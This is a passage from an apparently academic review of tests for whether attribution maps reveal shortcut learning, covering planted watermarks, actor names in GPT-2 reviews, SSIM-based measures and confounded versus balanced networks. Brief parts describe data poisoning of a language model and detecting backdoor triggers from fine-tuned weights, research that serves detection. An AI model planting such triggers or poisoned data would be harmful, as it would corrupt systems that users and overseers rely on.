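For language models, the closest counterpart is a test with actors' names. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. They then replaced the names in new reviews to test whether the model relied on them. The model classified 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% with the "negative" actor's name. For negative reviews, the "positive" actor's name reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model's classifications depended almost entirely on the inserted names. Accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points when the shortcut frequency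 was 0.1% and the name matched the label only 80% of the time.

Eshuijs and colleagues then found that a few attention heads, the units that move information between words, responded strongly to the planted names and pushed the output towards a label. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. The researchers based an attribution method on this finding. It selects the heads that most affect the choice between the labels and traces their output back to individual words.

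The test of this method includes a control that many others lack, because each of 1,000 reviews appeared once with the planted name and once with a random name. The researchers measured how well the attribution scores separated the two, and their own method and LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. But the planted name had occurred in dozens of training reviews, making it more common there than a random name, so the scores may reflect just its frequency rather than its association with the label. Testing a name that was equally common in positive and negative reviews would have helped distinguish these explanations.

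Here too, a model may not rely on a pattern that correlates with the label in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a collection of sentence pairs for patterns associated with the label, such as the two sentences sharing many words, and tested whether changing them affected the models' predictions. Two types of model used six of the ten patterns, and BERT alone used another three.

Work on larger language models often settles for other standards of correctness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models by deleting words, which causes problems when suppressors are present. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines a passage that contains the evidence for an answer with an irrelevant one, and its standard is the words that human annotators marked as evidence. The annotators agreed closely, but their agreement shows which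 words people would use, and a model may answer from memorized information instead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changes features inside a language model and observes the effect on the output. SHAP's importance scores correlated at less than 0.3 with the size of the effect, and their signs did not reliably predict its direction.

A high score for a planted word can be misleading. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each word by how much additional training changed a model's response to it. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated models trained on clean data, so the paper counts a word as suspicious only if its score is unusually high compared with its scores in a group of clean models.

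## Tests that compare a confounded model with a clean one

An attribution method gives a false positive when it highlights an artifact that the model does not use. A test with a single confounded model cannot reveal this fault, because that model uses the artifact and highlighting it is always correct. Adding a second model that does not use the artifact provides the probability that was missing in the horse watermark case, $P(M \mid \text{not } U)$, which is how often the method highlights the artifact when the model does not use it.

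The second model also provides a baseline for the scores. Hinns and Martens point out that an average importance of 15 for part of an image means little by itself, because the number depends on the method, the data and the model. It is more useful to know that the same part scores higher for one model than for another.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark called BAM around this comparison. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears in 1,000 pictures of each kind of scene, so the object carries no information about the scene.

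They trained one ResNet-50 network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing parts of the test pictures confirmed that each network could do without what the other needed (guessing gives 10%):

| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

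These two networks perform different tasks, so their maps explain the scores of different classes. For a finer comparison, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on pictures that differed only in the distribution of dogs. Dogs appeared in every picture of a fraction $k$ of the scene classes, which always included bamboo forests, and $k$ ranged from 10% to 100%. The probability that a picture shows a bamboo forest is 1/10 overall and $1/(10k)$ if it contains a dog. A picture with a dog is therefore certain to show a bamboo forest at $k = 10\%$ and could show either of two scene classes at 20%, while at 100% the dog gives no information about the scene.

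To check how much the networks relied on the dogs, the researchers removed them from test pictures of bamboo forests. Accuracy on these pictures fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the networks trained with dogs in up to six scene classes, and by at most 2 points for the other four networks. The dog's importance fell in one step, rather than gradually, as more scene classes contained dogs.

To compare two models, Yang and Kim scale each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and calculate $G_c(f)$, the average score inside a region $c$, such as the pasted object, over all correctly classified pictures. The model contrast score is

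$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

where $f_1$ is the model for which the object matters more. A good method should have a high score.

They also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which scores concepts instead of pixels. TCAV trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate pictures that contain a concept, such as "dog", from pictures that don't. The classifier's weights give a direction in activation space, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction would raise the score of a class.

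TCAV had the highest contrast between the object classifier and the scene classifier, with Grad-CAM a close second. In the series with dogs, these two also tracked the loss of accuracy most closely. Guided Backpropagation barely changed, and its maps showed the edges of the dog whether the dog identified the scene or appeared in every picture. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also changed much less than Grad-CAM.

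Ranking methods by the size of the contrast is unfair. Yang and Kim wanted to avoid comparing methods that work on different scales, but subtraction doesn't remove the scale. If all of a method's scores were half as large, its contrast would be too. Grad-CAM's smooth patches have a high average over a large region, while the gradient's scattered points have a low one. The correlation with the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on scale, and it ranks the same two methods first. But the loss is nearly a single step, so a high correlation mainly means that a method separated six networks from the other four.

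### One model, two pictures

BAM includes two further measures that need only one model. The input dependence rate (IDR) uses the scene classifier, for which the pasted object is a distraction. It is the share of correctly classified pictures in which the region gets less importance with the object than without it:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \text{share of pictures with } g_c(f, x_{\text{object}}) < g_c(f, x_{\text{no object}})$$

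Here $g_c$ is the average score inside the region for one picture. A random region gives about 50%. Grad-CAM and the gradient did best.

For the input independence rate (IIR), Yang and Kim start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels until adding it to a scene leaves the scores of all classes almost unchanged. The result $\delta$ still looks like a dog. The rate is the share of pictures in which adding it changes the importance of the region by less than 10%:

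$$\mathrm{IIR} = \text{share of pictures with } \frac{|g_c(f, x+\delta) - g_c(f, x)|}{g_c(f, x)} < 0.1$$

All methods except Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the region much more importance in over 80% of the pictures once the dog was there. Methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, are especially likely to react to a visible pattern like this.

This result is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because a pattern can leave the output unchanged when some of its pixels raise a class score and others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so a map that described both effects correctly would still highlight the dog. The choice of measure also matters, since the gradient did well on both of these rates but had a low model contrast score.

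### Concepts that a model encodes but does not use

Later work on skin cancer qualifies TCAV's good result in BAM. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on photographs of skin lesions, with an artificial microscope lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, depending on the network. They then examined the clean network, whose training pictures contained no lens, using sets of test pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94.

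Two common concept methods gave false positives. A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations, and its score for the lens rose with the correlation in the test pictures, reaching 12% of the total importance given to all concepts and classes. Scores based on concept activation vectors, which TCAV uses, were also high. Early layers encode the lens in any network because it is visible in the pictures, but the clean network filtered it out before the final layers.

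ICON, the researchers' own method, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. It gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of the clean network, and up to 43% at the output of the confounded networks. TCAV may not have had this difficulty on BAM, because BAM's examples of the dog concept came from a collection in which dogs were equally common in all scenes.

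### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

The experimenters in BAM knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would also help someone who did not know which artifact to look for. They used hand radiographs sorted into five stages of development, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a text tag with a hospital's initials, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty class.

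Their reliance check is the spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the artifact, $x^{+}$ the same image with it, $\hat{y}$ the model's predicted class and $j$ the class that had the artifact in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

This score is the proportion of images whose predicted class changes to $j$ when the artifact appears. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as confounded if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. The upper cut-off is strict because the artifact has to override everything else in the image. The two cut-offs exclude models that rely only partly on the artifact, which are probably more common in practice and harder to detect.

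For attribution maps, all the measures are SSIM values, which are 1 for identical images. The results for the tag in hand radiographs were as follows:

| Measure | What it compares | Desired value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | The confounded model's map of a tagged image with the reference mask | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
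| Cause for concern (CCM) | The two models' maps of an untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (FAM) | The two models' maps of a tagged image | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the mask (FAM-GT) | The clean model's map of a tagged image with the reference mask | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues read values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. By this rule, the methods find a visible tag when the model relies on it. But even the clean model's maps are moderately similar to the mask, so a developer could wrongly conclude that it relied on the tag.

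The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ only in the model. Training on confounded data raised the similarity to the mask from 0.56 to 0.65 for the gradient and from 0.46 to 0.67 for Integrated Gradients. But with the dog photographs, the gradient's map matched the mask slightly better for the clean model (0.76) than for the confounded one (0.71).

Only one of the two models uses the tag, so their maps should be less alike on tagged images than on untagged ones. The second and third rows show that the maps were instead more alike on tagged images in eleven of the twelve combinations of method and dataset. One possible reason is that the methods assign importance to the tag in both models.

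A high cause-for-concern value, such as Guided Backpropagation's 0.75, means that someone who looked only at untagged images would be unlikely to notice a problem. The value can be high even if the method is accurate, because both models may classify an untagged hand by its bones, and accurate maps for the two models would then look alike.

The blurred background was harder to find. The known-signal measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hands and did not exceed 0.35 for the knees or the dogs. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the blurred hand radiographs, so the size of the failure is uncertain. It is also risky to compare the blurred-background values directly with the tag values, because the mask for a tag is small and the mask for a blurred background is large.

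TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it failed on blur. From these measurements and a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations can at best confirm that a model relies on a visible artifact someone already suspects.

### Whether image similarity is a fair yardstick

How far these results can be trusted depends on how SSIM behaves when applied to attribution maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper that used SSIM to compare maps before and after randomising a network's weights, already cautioned that measuring similarity as people perceive it was an open research problem. For a small window at the same position in two maps $A$ and $B$, the index is

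$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A\,m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{k_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k_2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores in the window. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The value for the whole image is the average over all windows.

If both maps are blank in a window, both factors equal 1. If a tag touches 10% of the windows and the mask is blank everywhere else, a completely blank attribution map would therefore score about 0.9 against the mask. Both factors are also close to 1, whatever the maps show, when the values in both maps are small compared with the constants.

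In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used artificial maps to demonstrate the problem on a task with two simple shapes and a planted stripe. Their "ideal" maps highlighted the stripe for the confounded model and the shape for the clean one. The random maps were noise.

| Artificial maps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
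| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The ideal maps never highlight the artifact for a clean model, yet their false-alarm value is almost as bad as it can be. A high value therefore does not prove that a method highlights the artifact for a clean model. The rule for interpreting SSIM values also doesn't transfer between experiments. Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images, while two random maps scored 0.996 here. In their FAM-GT values, part of the similarity to the mask may also come from areas that are blank in both the map and the mask. The difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT is more trustworthy because both use the same mask and method, although it can still change if one model produces noisier maps.

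Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that if two maps have fixed means and variances and their covariance is not negative, SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. Adding random noise to a method's maps can therefore lower SSIM and give the method a low false-alarm value. Binder and colleagues were criticising tests that randomise a network's weights, but their argument applies to any two models. The gradient is known to be noisy in ReLU networks, which may be one reason it seems to raise fewer false alarms than Guided Backpropagation.

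Interpreting the cause-for-concern values also requires knowing how much the maps of two clean models differ. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice to detect collapsed lungs in chest radiographs, starting from different random weights. The SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.64 for XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. A value of 0.39 between a confounded and a clean model could therefore result from different starting weights alone. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have compared their clean models in the same way.

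### Allowing for differences between clean models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, made this allowance. They trained twelve ordinary ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. If $z$ is the suspect network's map of an image and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the maps of the ordinary networks, their anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to each } z_i}{\text{average distance between pairs of } z_i}$$

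Noise does not improve a method's score, because it increases the denominator as well as the numerator. The distance measure is LPIPS, which compares images by the internal features of a neural network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

Four of the suspect networks were trained on data in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images had the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Denain and Steinhardt counted a network as detected if its average anomaly score on 50 ordinary images was higher than every reference network's. Integrated Gradients detected all four, Guided Backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. Maps of images without the artifact can therefore reveal that a network is unusual, at least when a dozen normal networks are available for comparison.

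The researchers then tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images with the printed number than for images without it. For Integrated Gradients, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.77 and 0.85 for the three networks with weaker associations. It was only 0.42 for the network trained with a number on every image, which is no better than guessing. Grad-CAM did poorly on all four networks, scoring between 0.53 and 0.55, although it had been the best pixel-based method in BAM. The size of the artifacts may explain why it did worse here. BAM's objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, while Grad-CAM's coarse grid can easily miss a number in a corner.

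Denain and Steinhardt designed their test to be easy, using reference networks with the same architecture and training settings as the network being tested. They therefore give more weight to a method failing the test than to one passing it.

### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

Cardozo and colleagues abandon fixed measures of distance altogether. If explanations contain information about a model's reliance on an artifact, a classifier should be able to learn it from examples. Their procedure is as follows:

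1. Train 100 confounded and 100 clean models, each from a different random start.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images.

The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of confounded and clean models, there is one bit of uncertainty about where an explanation came from, and the lowest possible loss for the classifier is

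$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because real classifiers rarely come close enough to the lowest loss. The score also allows comparisons between attribution maps and other kinds of explanation, such as lists of influential training examples.

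EDS was 0.82 for the ideal artificial maps and 0.51 for the random ones, as expected. The researchers then applied Integrated Gradients to networks trained on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artifact was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image.

| Artifact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without artifact | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without artifact |
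|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The "other classes" columns cover images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class it marked in training. Even on these images, the classifier did better than chance, and on 3dshapes it was almost never wrong. Contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, Cardozo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps contain substantial information about reliance on unknown artifacts, but often in a form that people cannot see.

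The result is convincing as a claim about information, but it is less useful to a developer. The artifact was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier, which had learned from 140 models labeled with the correct answer. A developer with a single suspect model has no such collection and would have to guess the artifact first to build one.

The classifier also probably did not detect what an attribution map is supposed to show. By the researchers' definition, ideal maps for the two kinds of model are identical on artifact-free images from other classes, and the artificial ideal maps indeed had an EDS of 0.49 on these images. The real maps scored up to 1.00, so they must have differed in some other way. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a planted shortcut can change how a network processes unrelated classes. That would be useful to know, but a map that reflects such a change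 is not necessarily highlighting the artifact.

Another possible cause is that the confounded models had been trained on many images with stripes or noise, while the clean ones had been trained on none. Training on such images might change a network's maps even if the artifact were equally common in every class. The comparison by Adebayo and colleagues has the same weakness, since their clean models may have reacted to the tag partly because it was absent from their training images.

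A balanced training set removes the difference in exposure to the artifact. The most balanced network in BAM's dog series had seen a dog in every picture, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also compares a suspect model with one trained on balanced data. But a balanced model may use the artifact as a suppressor, so an attribution that highlights the artifact is not clearly a false alarm. Separating the effects of exposure and association requires confounded, balanced and clean models of the same design, which Clark and colleagues trained for their watermark experiments.

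## Three training sets and the predictions of rival hypotheses

In *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, Clark and colleagues trained networks of the same design on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, a watermark is evidence that the animal is a dog. In the balanced version, the watermark is just as common but unrelated to the animal, and in the clean version it never appears.

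### The photographs and the watermark

The photographs, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, show 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. The watermark is a Q-shaped logo with a line of text, centred in the upper part of the image.

| Training set | Dogs with the watermark | Cats with the watermark | All images with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% |

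The mark is translucent. If $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, adding the mark changes it to

$$x' = 1 - m(1 - x)$$

where $m$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 on the logo and text and is 1 everywhere else. With $m = 0.2$, a black pixel becomes fairly bright (0.8) and a white one stays white. The photograph is still there under the mark, at a fifth of its original contrast. A network that detects the mark could in principle undo the change, since $x = 1 - (1-x')/m$, and this is how the mark can act as a suppressor.

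The researchers divided the photographs at random into 6,720 for training, 1,440 for validation and 1,440 for testing, and did this five times. For each division, they trained five networks on each of the three training sets, starting from different random weights, which gives 25 networks per training set. The three training sets in a division contain the same photographs, so the test photographs are new to every network trained on that division. The networks are small, with three convolutional layers.

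The attribution maps use two versions of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. Combined with the three training sets, this makes six conditions, all with the same animals. The attribution methods are Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, with the same settings throughout.

### What each comparison isolates

Adding the watermark to a test photograph while keeping the network fixed changes only the pixels under the mark, so any change in the attribution map is due to the mark. But that change could come from the mark's bright, sharp-edged shape, from what the network has learned about the mark, or from both, and this comparison can't separate them.

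Comparing a confounded network with a balanced one separates the rival hypotheses. Half of each network's training images carried the watermark, and both networks are given the same watermarked photograph. They differ only in whether the watermark was correlated with the label during training. If an attribution map can show that a network learned a shortcut, the two networks' maps should differ.

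The mark is uninformative for both the balanced and the clean networks. However, only the balanced networks could learn to subtract or ignore it during training, because the clean networks' inputs don't contain it until the test.

Without a balanced set, as in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the effects of association and exposure can cancel. Suppose an attribution method gives extra importance to informative features and to unfamiliar ones. It would raise the watermark's importance for the confounded network, where the watermark is informative, and for the clean network, where it is unfamiliar. The difference between the two could then be close to zero even though the method responds to what the network learned.

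Hinns and Martens's zebra experiment has a related weakness, because watermarking more of the zebras made the mark both more informative and more familiar. They changed even more at once in another comparison. One network learned from photographs of actions that always took place in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. A second network also learned from photographs with other settings and from randomly cropped and flipped images. Its maps gave more importance to the person, but the cropping and flipping may have contributed to that.

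*Feature salience* tests findings about a network against explicit alternatives, a practice that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper argues that a network with random weights is only one possible alternative. Such a network has learned nothing about cats, dogs or watermarks, so comparing with it can show only whether training matters at all. A balanced network is a much closer control because it has learned to recognise the animals and has been trained on the watermark as often as the confounded network, and lacks only the association.

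### Whether the networks rely on the watermark

In the confounded set, the watermark alone allows a prediction that is right 80% of the time:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

By symmetry, the probability that an unmarked image shows a cat is also 0.8. In the balanced set, both probabilities are 0.5, so the mark gives no information about whether an image shows a cat.

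Clark and colleagues report performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. For a classifier that uses only the watermark, counting ties as half, it is $0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.8$ on confounded data and 0.5 on the other two sets. The networks reached these values, in percent:

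| Networks trained on | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded set | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Clean set | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks lose 13 points when the watermark stops being informative, while the balanced networks stay near 89 on all three test sets. The confounded networks must therefore rely partly on the watermark. If they relied on it alone, they would score 50 on clean images instead of 86.3.

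A rough calculation gives an idea of how strong this partial reliance is. Suppose that a network adds up the evidence from the animal and from the mark, measured as log-odds, and treats the mark exactly as the training data warrant. A mark then multiplies the odds of "dog" by 4, and a missing mark divides them by 4. Suppose also that the evidence from the animal has a normal distribution with the same spread for dogs and cats, and that by itself it ranks 86.3% of pairs correctly, as on the clean images. For a random pair of one dog and one cat, this gives:

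| Which of the two has the mark | Share of pairs, confounded data | Share of pairs, balanced data | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 32% | 50% | 86.3% |
| Only the dog | 64% | 25% | 99.1% |
| Only the cat | 4% | 25% | 43.2% |

The weighted averages are 92.8 for confounded data and 78.7 for balanced data, close to the measured 92.3 and 79.0. Other ways of combining the evidence could produce similar figures, but it is hard to argue from these numbers that the networks barely used the watermark.

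In the same calculation, adding the mark to unmarked images changes about two thirds of the "cat" predictions to "dog". The watermark experiment therefore covers partial reliance, which Adebayo and colleagues excluded with their 85% cut-off.

Networks can rely more heavily on a confounder when trained on other kinds of data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks that relied almost exclusively on a planted confounder when it was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities. They relied on the confounder less when it was more weakly associated with the class and only one combination of class and confounder was rare. In the cat and dog set, marked cats and unmarked dogs are both rare, but together they make up a fifth of the training images, which was probably enough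 for the networks to keep learning about the animals.

The clean networks are an imperfect control. Their score falls from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test images have a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the marks are on dogs. The unfamiliar mark therefore affects their output, probably pushing it towards "cat" on average. An attribution map that gave the mark some importance would not be entirely wrong, even though these networks never learned anything about watermarks.

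Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the watermark at a random position in each marked image. The confounded networks again relied on the watermark, scoring 91.8 on confounded data, 79.3 on balanced data and 86.9 on clean images.

### Relative importance on the watermark

The outcome of the experiment is a single number for each attribution map, the relative importance on the watermark (RIW). It is the average importance of the pixels under the mark divided by the average importance of all pixels:

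$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{|W|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\dfrac{1}{D}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $W$ is the set of pixels in the logo and text, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $a_i$ is the absolute importance of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels.

The mark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1% of the image. If these pixels receive 24.2% of the total importance, RIW = 24.2/12.1 = 2. The average pixel under the mark is then twice as important as the average pixel in the image, and about 2.3 times as important as the average pixel outside the mark. A map that spreads importance evenly has an RIW of 1, and a map that highlights only the mark has the maximum, 8.3. RIW equals the importance mass accuracy from XAI-TRIS divided by the mask's share of the image. This division makes scores easier to compare across masks of different sizes.

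Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a ratio of this form, which they called relative relevance, in 2019 to track how much importance LRP gave to the ball, the paddle and the tunnel as a network learned to play the Atari game Breakout. Clark and colleagues take absolute values first, so a pixel counts equally whether it is evidence for "dog" or for "cat".

RIW is a ratio, so it also falls when the animal gains importance and the watermark's importance stays the same. The pixels under the watermark still show some of the photograph, and a network may need them to recognise an ear. The RIW of the unmarked version of the same photograph helps because it shows how much importance that area receives without the watermark.

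### What the hypotheses predict

Clark and colleagues consider five hypotheses about what makes an attribution method give importance to a watermark.

Under the informativeness hypothesis, attribution methods assign importance to features that helped the network predict the label. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted the watermark in the horse photographs this way, and developers who use maps to look for shortcuts make the same assumption. RIW should then be much higher for confounded networks than for the others. When the watermark has a fixed position, RIW should also be about as high for images without the mark as for images with it, because an empty space at the top of the image indicates a cat as reliably as the mark indicates a dog.

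The suppression hypothesis builds on the theory that good models give weight to uninformative features to remove noise. Balanced networks should then have a much higher RIW than clean ones, which never had a watermark to remove. Confounded networks may have a slightly higher RIW than balanced ones, because for them the watermark is noise but also helps predict the class. Clark and colleagues make no separate prediction for images without a watermark. A network has to detect whether a watermark is present before it can subtract one, so the area where the watermark would be might also receive some importance.

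If RIW depends on the mark's novelty, it should be high only when a clean network is given a marked image, the only case in which the mark is unlike anything in the training data.

Salience is how strongly a structure stands out in an image through its brightness, contrast or edges. If importance follows salience, RIW should be high whenever the mark is visible, and the training set should make little difference. Clark and colleagues also calculated RIW for two maps that involve no network, a Laplace edge filter and the brightness of the image itself. Their values must be the same for all three training sets, so they give an example of the RIW to expect if importance depended only on salience.

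The fifth possibility is that none of these explanations holds, or that several of them operate together.

| Hypothesis | Confounded, mark | Confounded, no mark | Balanced, mark | Balanced, no mark | Clean, mark | Clean, no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | High | High if the position is fixed | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Suppression | High | Not specified | High, perhaps slightly less | Not specified | Low | Low |
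| Novelty | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Salience | High | Low | High | Low | High | Low |
| None, or several together | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any |

"Low" means an RIW of about 1. The predictions cover direction and rough size, and the paper sets no threshold for "high".

Clark and colleagues argue that a map reflects what the network has learned only under the informativeness or suppression hypothesis, and that only informativeness would make it useful for quality control. The second claim is convincing because a developer should treat a confounder very differently from a suppressor. The first is a little too strict, since the watermark did affect the output of the clean networks. A method that gave the watermark importance for that reason would reflect a real property of the network, though not a shortcut.

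### How well the design separates them

The informativeness and salience hypotheses are the easiest to tell apart. On marked images, informativeness predicts a large difference between confounded and balanced networks, while salience predicts almost none.

Although the confounded networks rely on the watermark only partly, a rough estimate suggests that a perfect attribution method should still show a clear difference between them and a balanced network, in which the watermark does not improve performance. The estimate uses Zhou and colleagues' way of dividing the credit for a model's accuracy, described earlier, with AUROC as the measure of performance. The watermark raises AUROC from 50 to 80 if it is added first and from 86.3 to 92.3 if it is added second, an average of 18 points. The animal raises it from 50 to 86.3 or from 80 to 92.3, an average of 24.3. The watermark's share is therefore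 about 43%, which corresponds to an RIW of 3.5. This number is only a guide, because no attribution method computes this quantity for a single image.

The prediction for unmarked images is less certain. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that attribution methods highlight what is present in an image and usually cannot show that something missing affected the output. They trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. For images without one, Integrated Gradients highlighted the pixels of other colours without indicating that green mattered.

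A second experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows that this can hide a shortcut. They used photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a coloured patch next to it. During training, they penalised the network for any importance that the patch received in maps for the "benign" score. The network then classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly when there was no patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. This showed in maps of the "malignant" score for benign images, where the patch had negative importance. Penalising that importance as well raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 17% to 43%.

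A low RIW for confounded networks on unmarked images would therefore be weak evidence against informativeness, because the method might respond to informative features and still be unable to show an absence. A map can highlight an empty place, though, as Grad-CAM did in the textbook exercise with the white square. The version with a random position partly avoids the problem, because the absence of a mark is then a property of the whole image, and informativeness no longer predicts a high RIW in any particular unmarked area. Comparing the two versions is a further test, because informativeness predicts a smaller difference between marked and unmarked images when the position is fixed than when it is random, while salience predicts the same difference in both.

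Suppression is harder to test. The balanced networks' steady scores could mean that they subtract the watermark or that they have learned to ignore it. If they ignore it, there is no suppression for a map to show, and a low RIW would not indicate how the method treats suppressors. The benefit of subtracting the watermark is probably small, because it covers an eighth of the image and often lies on background. A slightly higher RIW for confounded than for balanced networks would also be ambiguous, because the method could be responding weakly to informativeness or highlighting suppressors a little more when they are also informative.

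Suppression and novelty also have opposite effects on the comparison of balanced and clean networks. If both play a part, their effects may cancel, so finding no difference would not rule out either. A clear difference would show only which effect is stronger.

A combination of explanations is the hardest case to exclude. The watermark could receive importance from the confounded networks because it is informative, from the balanced ones because it is a suppressor, and from the clean ones because it is new. If the method cannot show absences, RIW would then be high in all three conditions with a mark and low in all three without one, which is the pattern that salience predicts. The measured values do follow this pattern, apart from some differences between the training sets. Salience is the simpler explanation, since it needs one mechanism instead of three that happen to produce effects of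 similar size. But the six conditions cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the mark is equally conspicuous wherever it appears. Distinguishing them requires changing how the mark appears in the input while keeping its relation to the label, which Clark and colleagues did by reversing the numbers that stand for light and dark.

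## What the watermark and lightness experiments found

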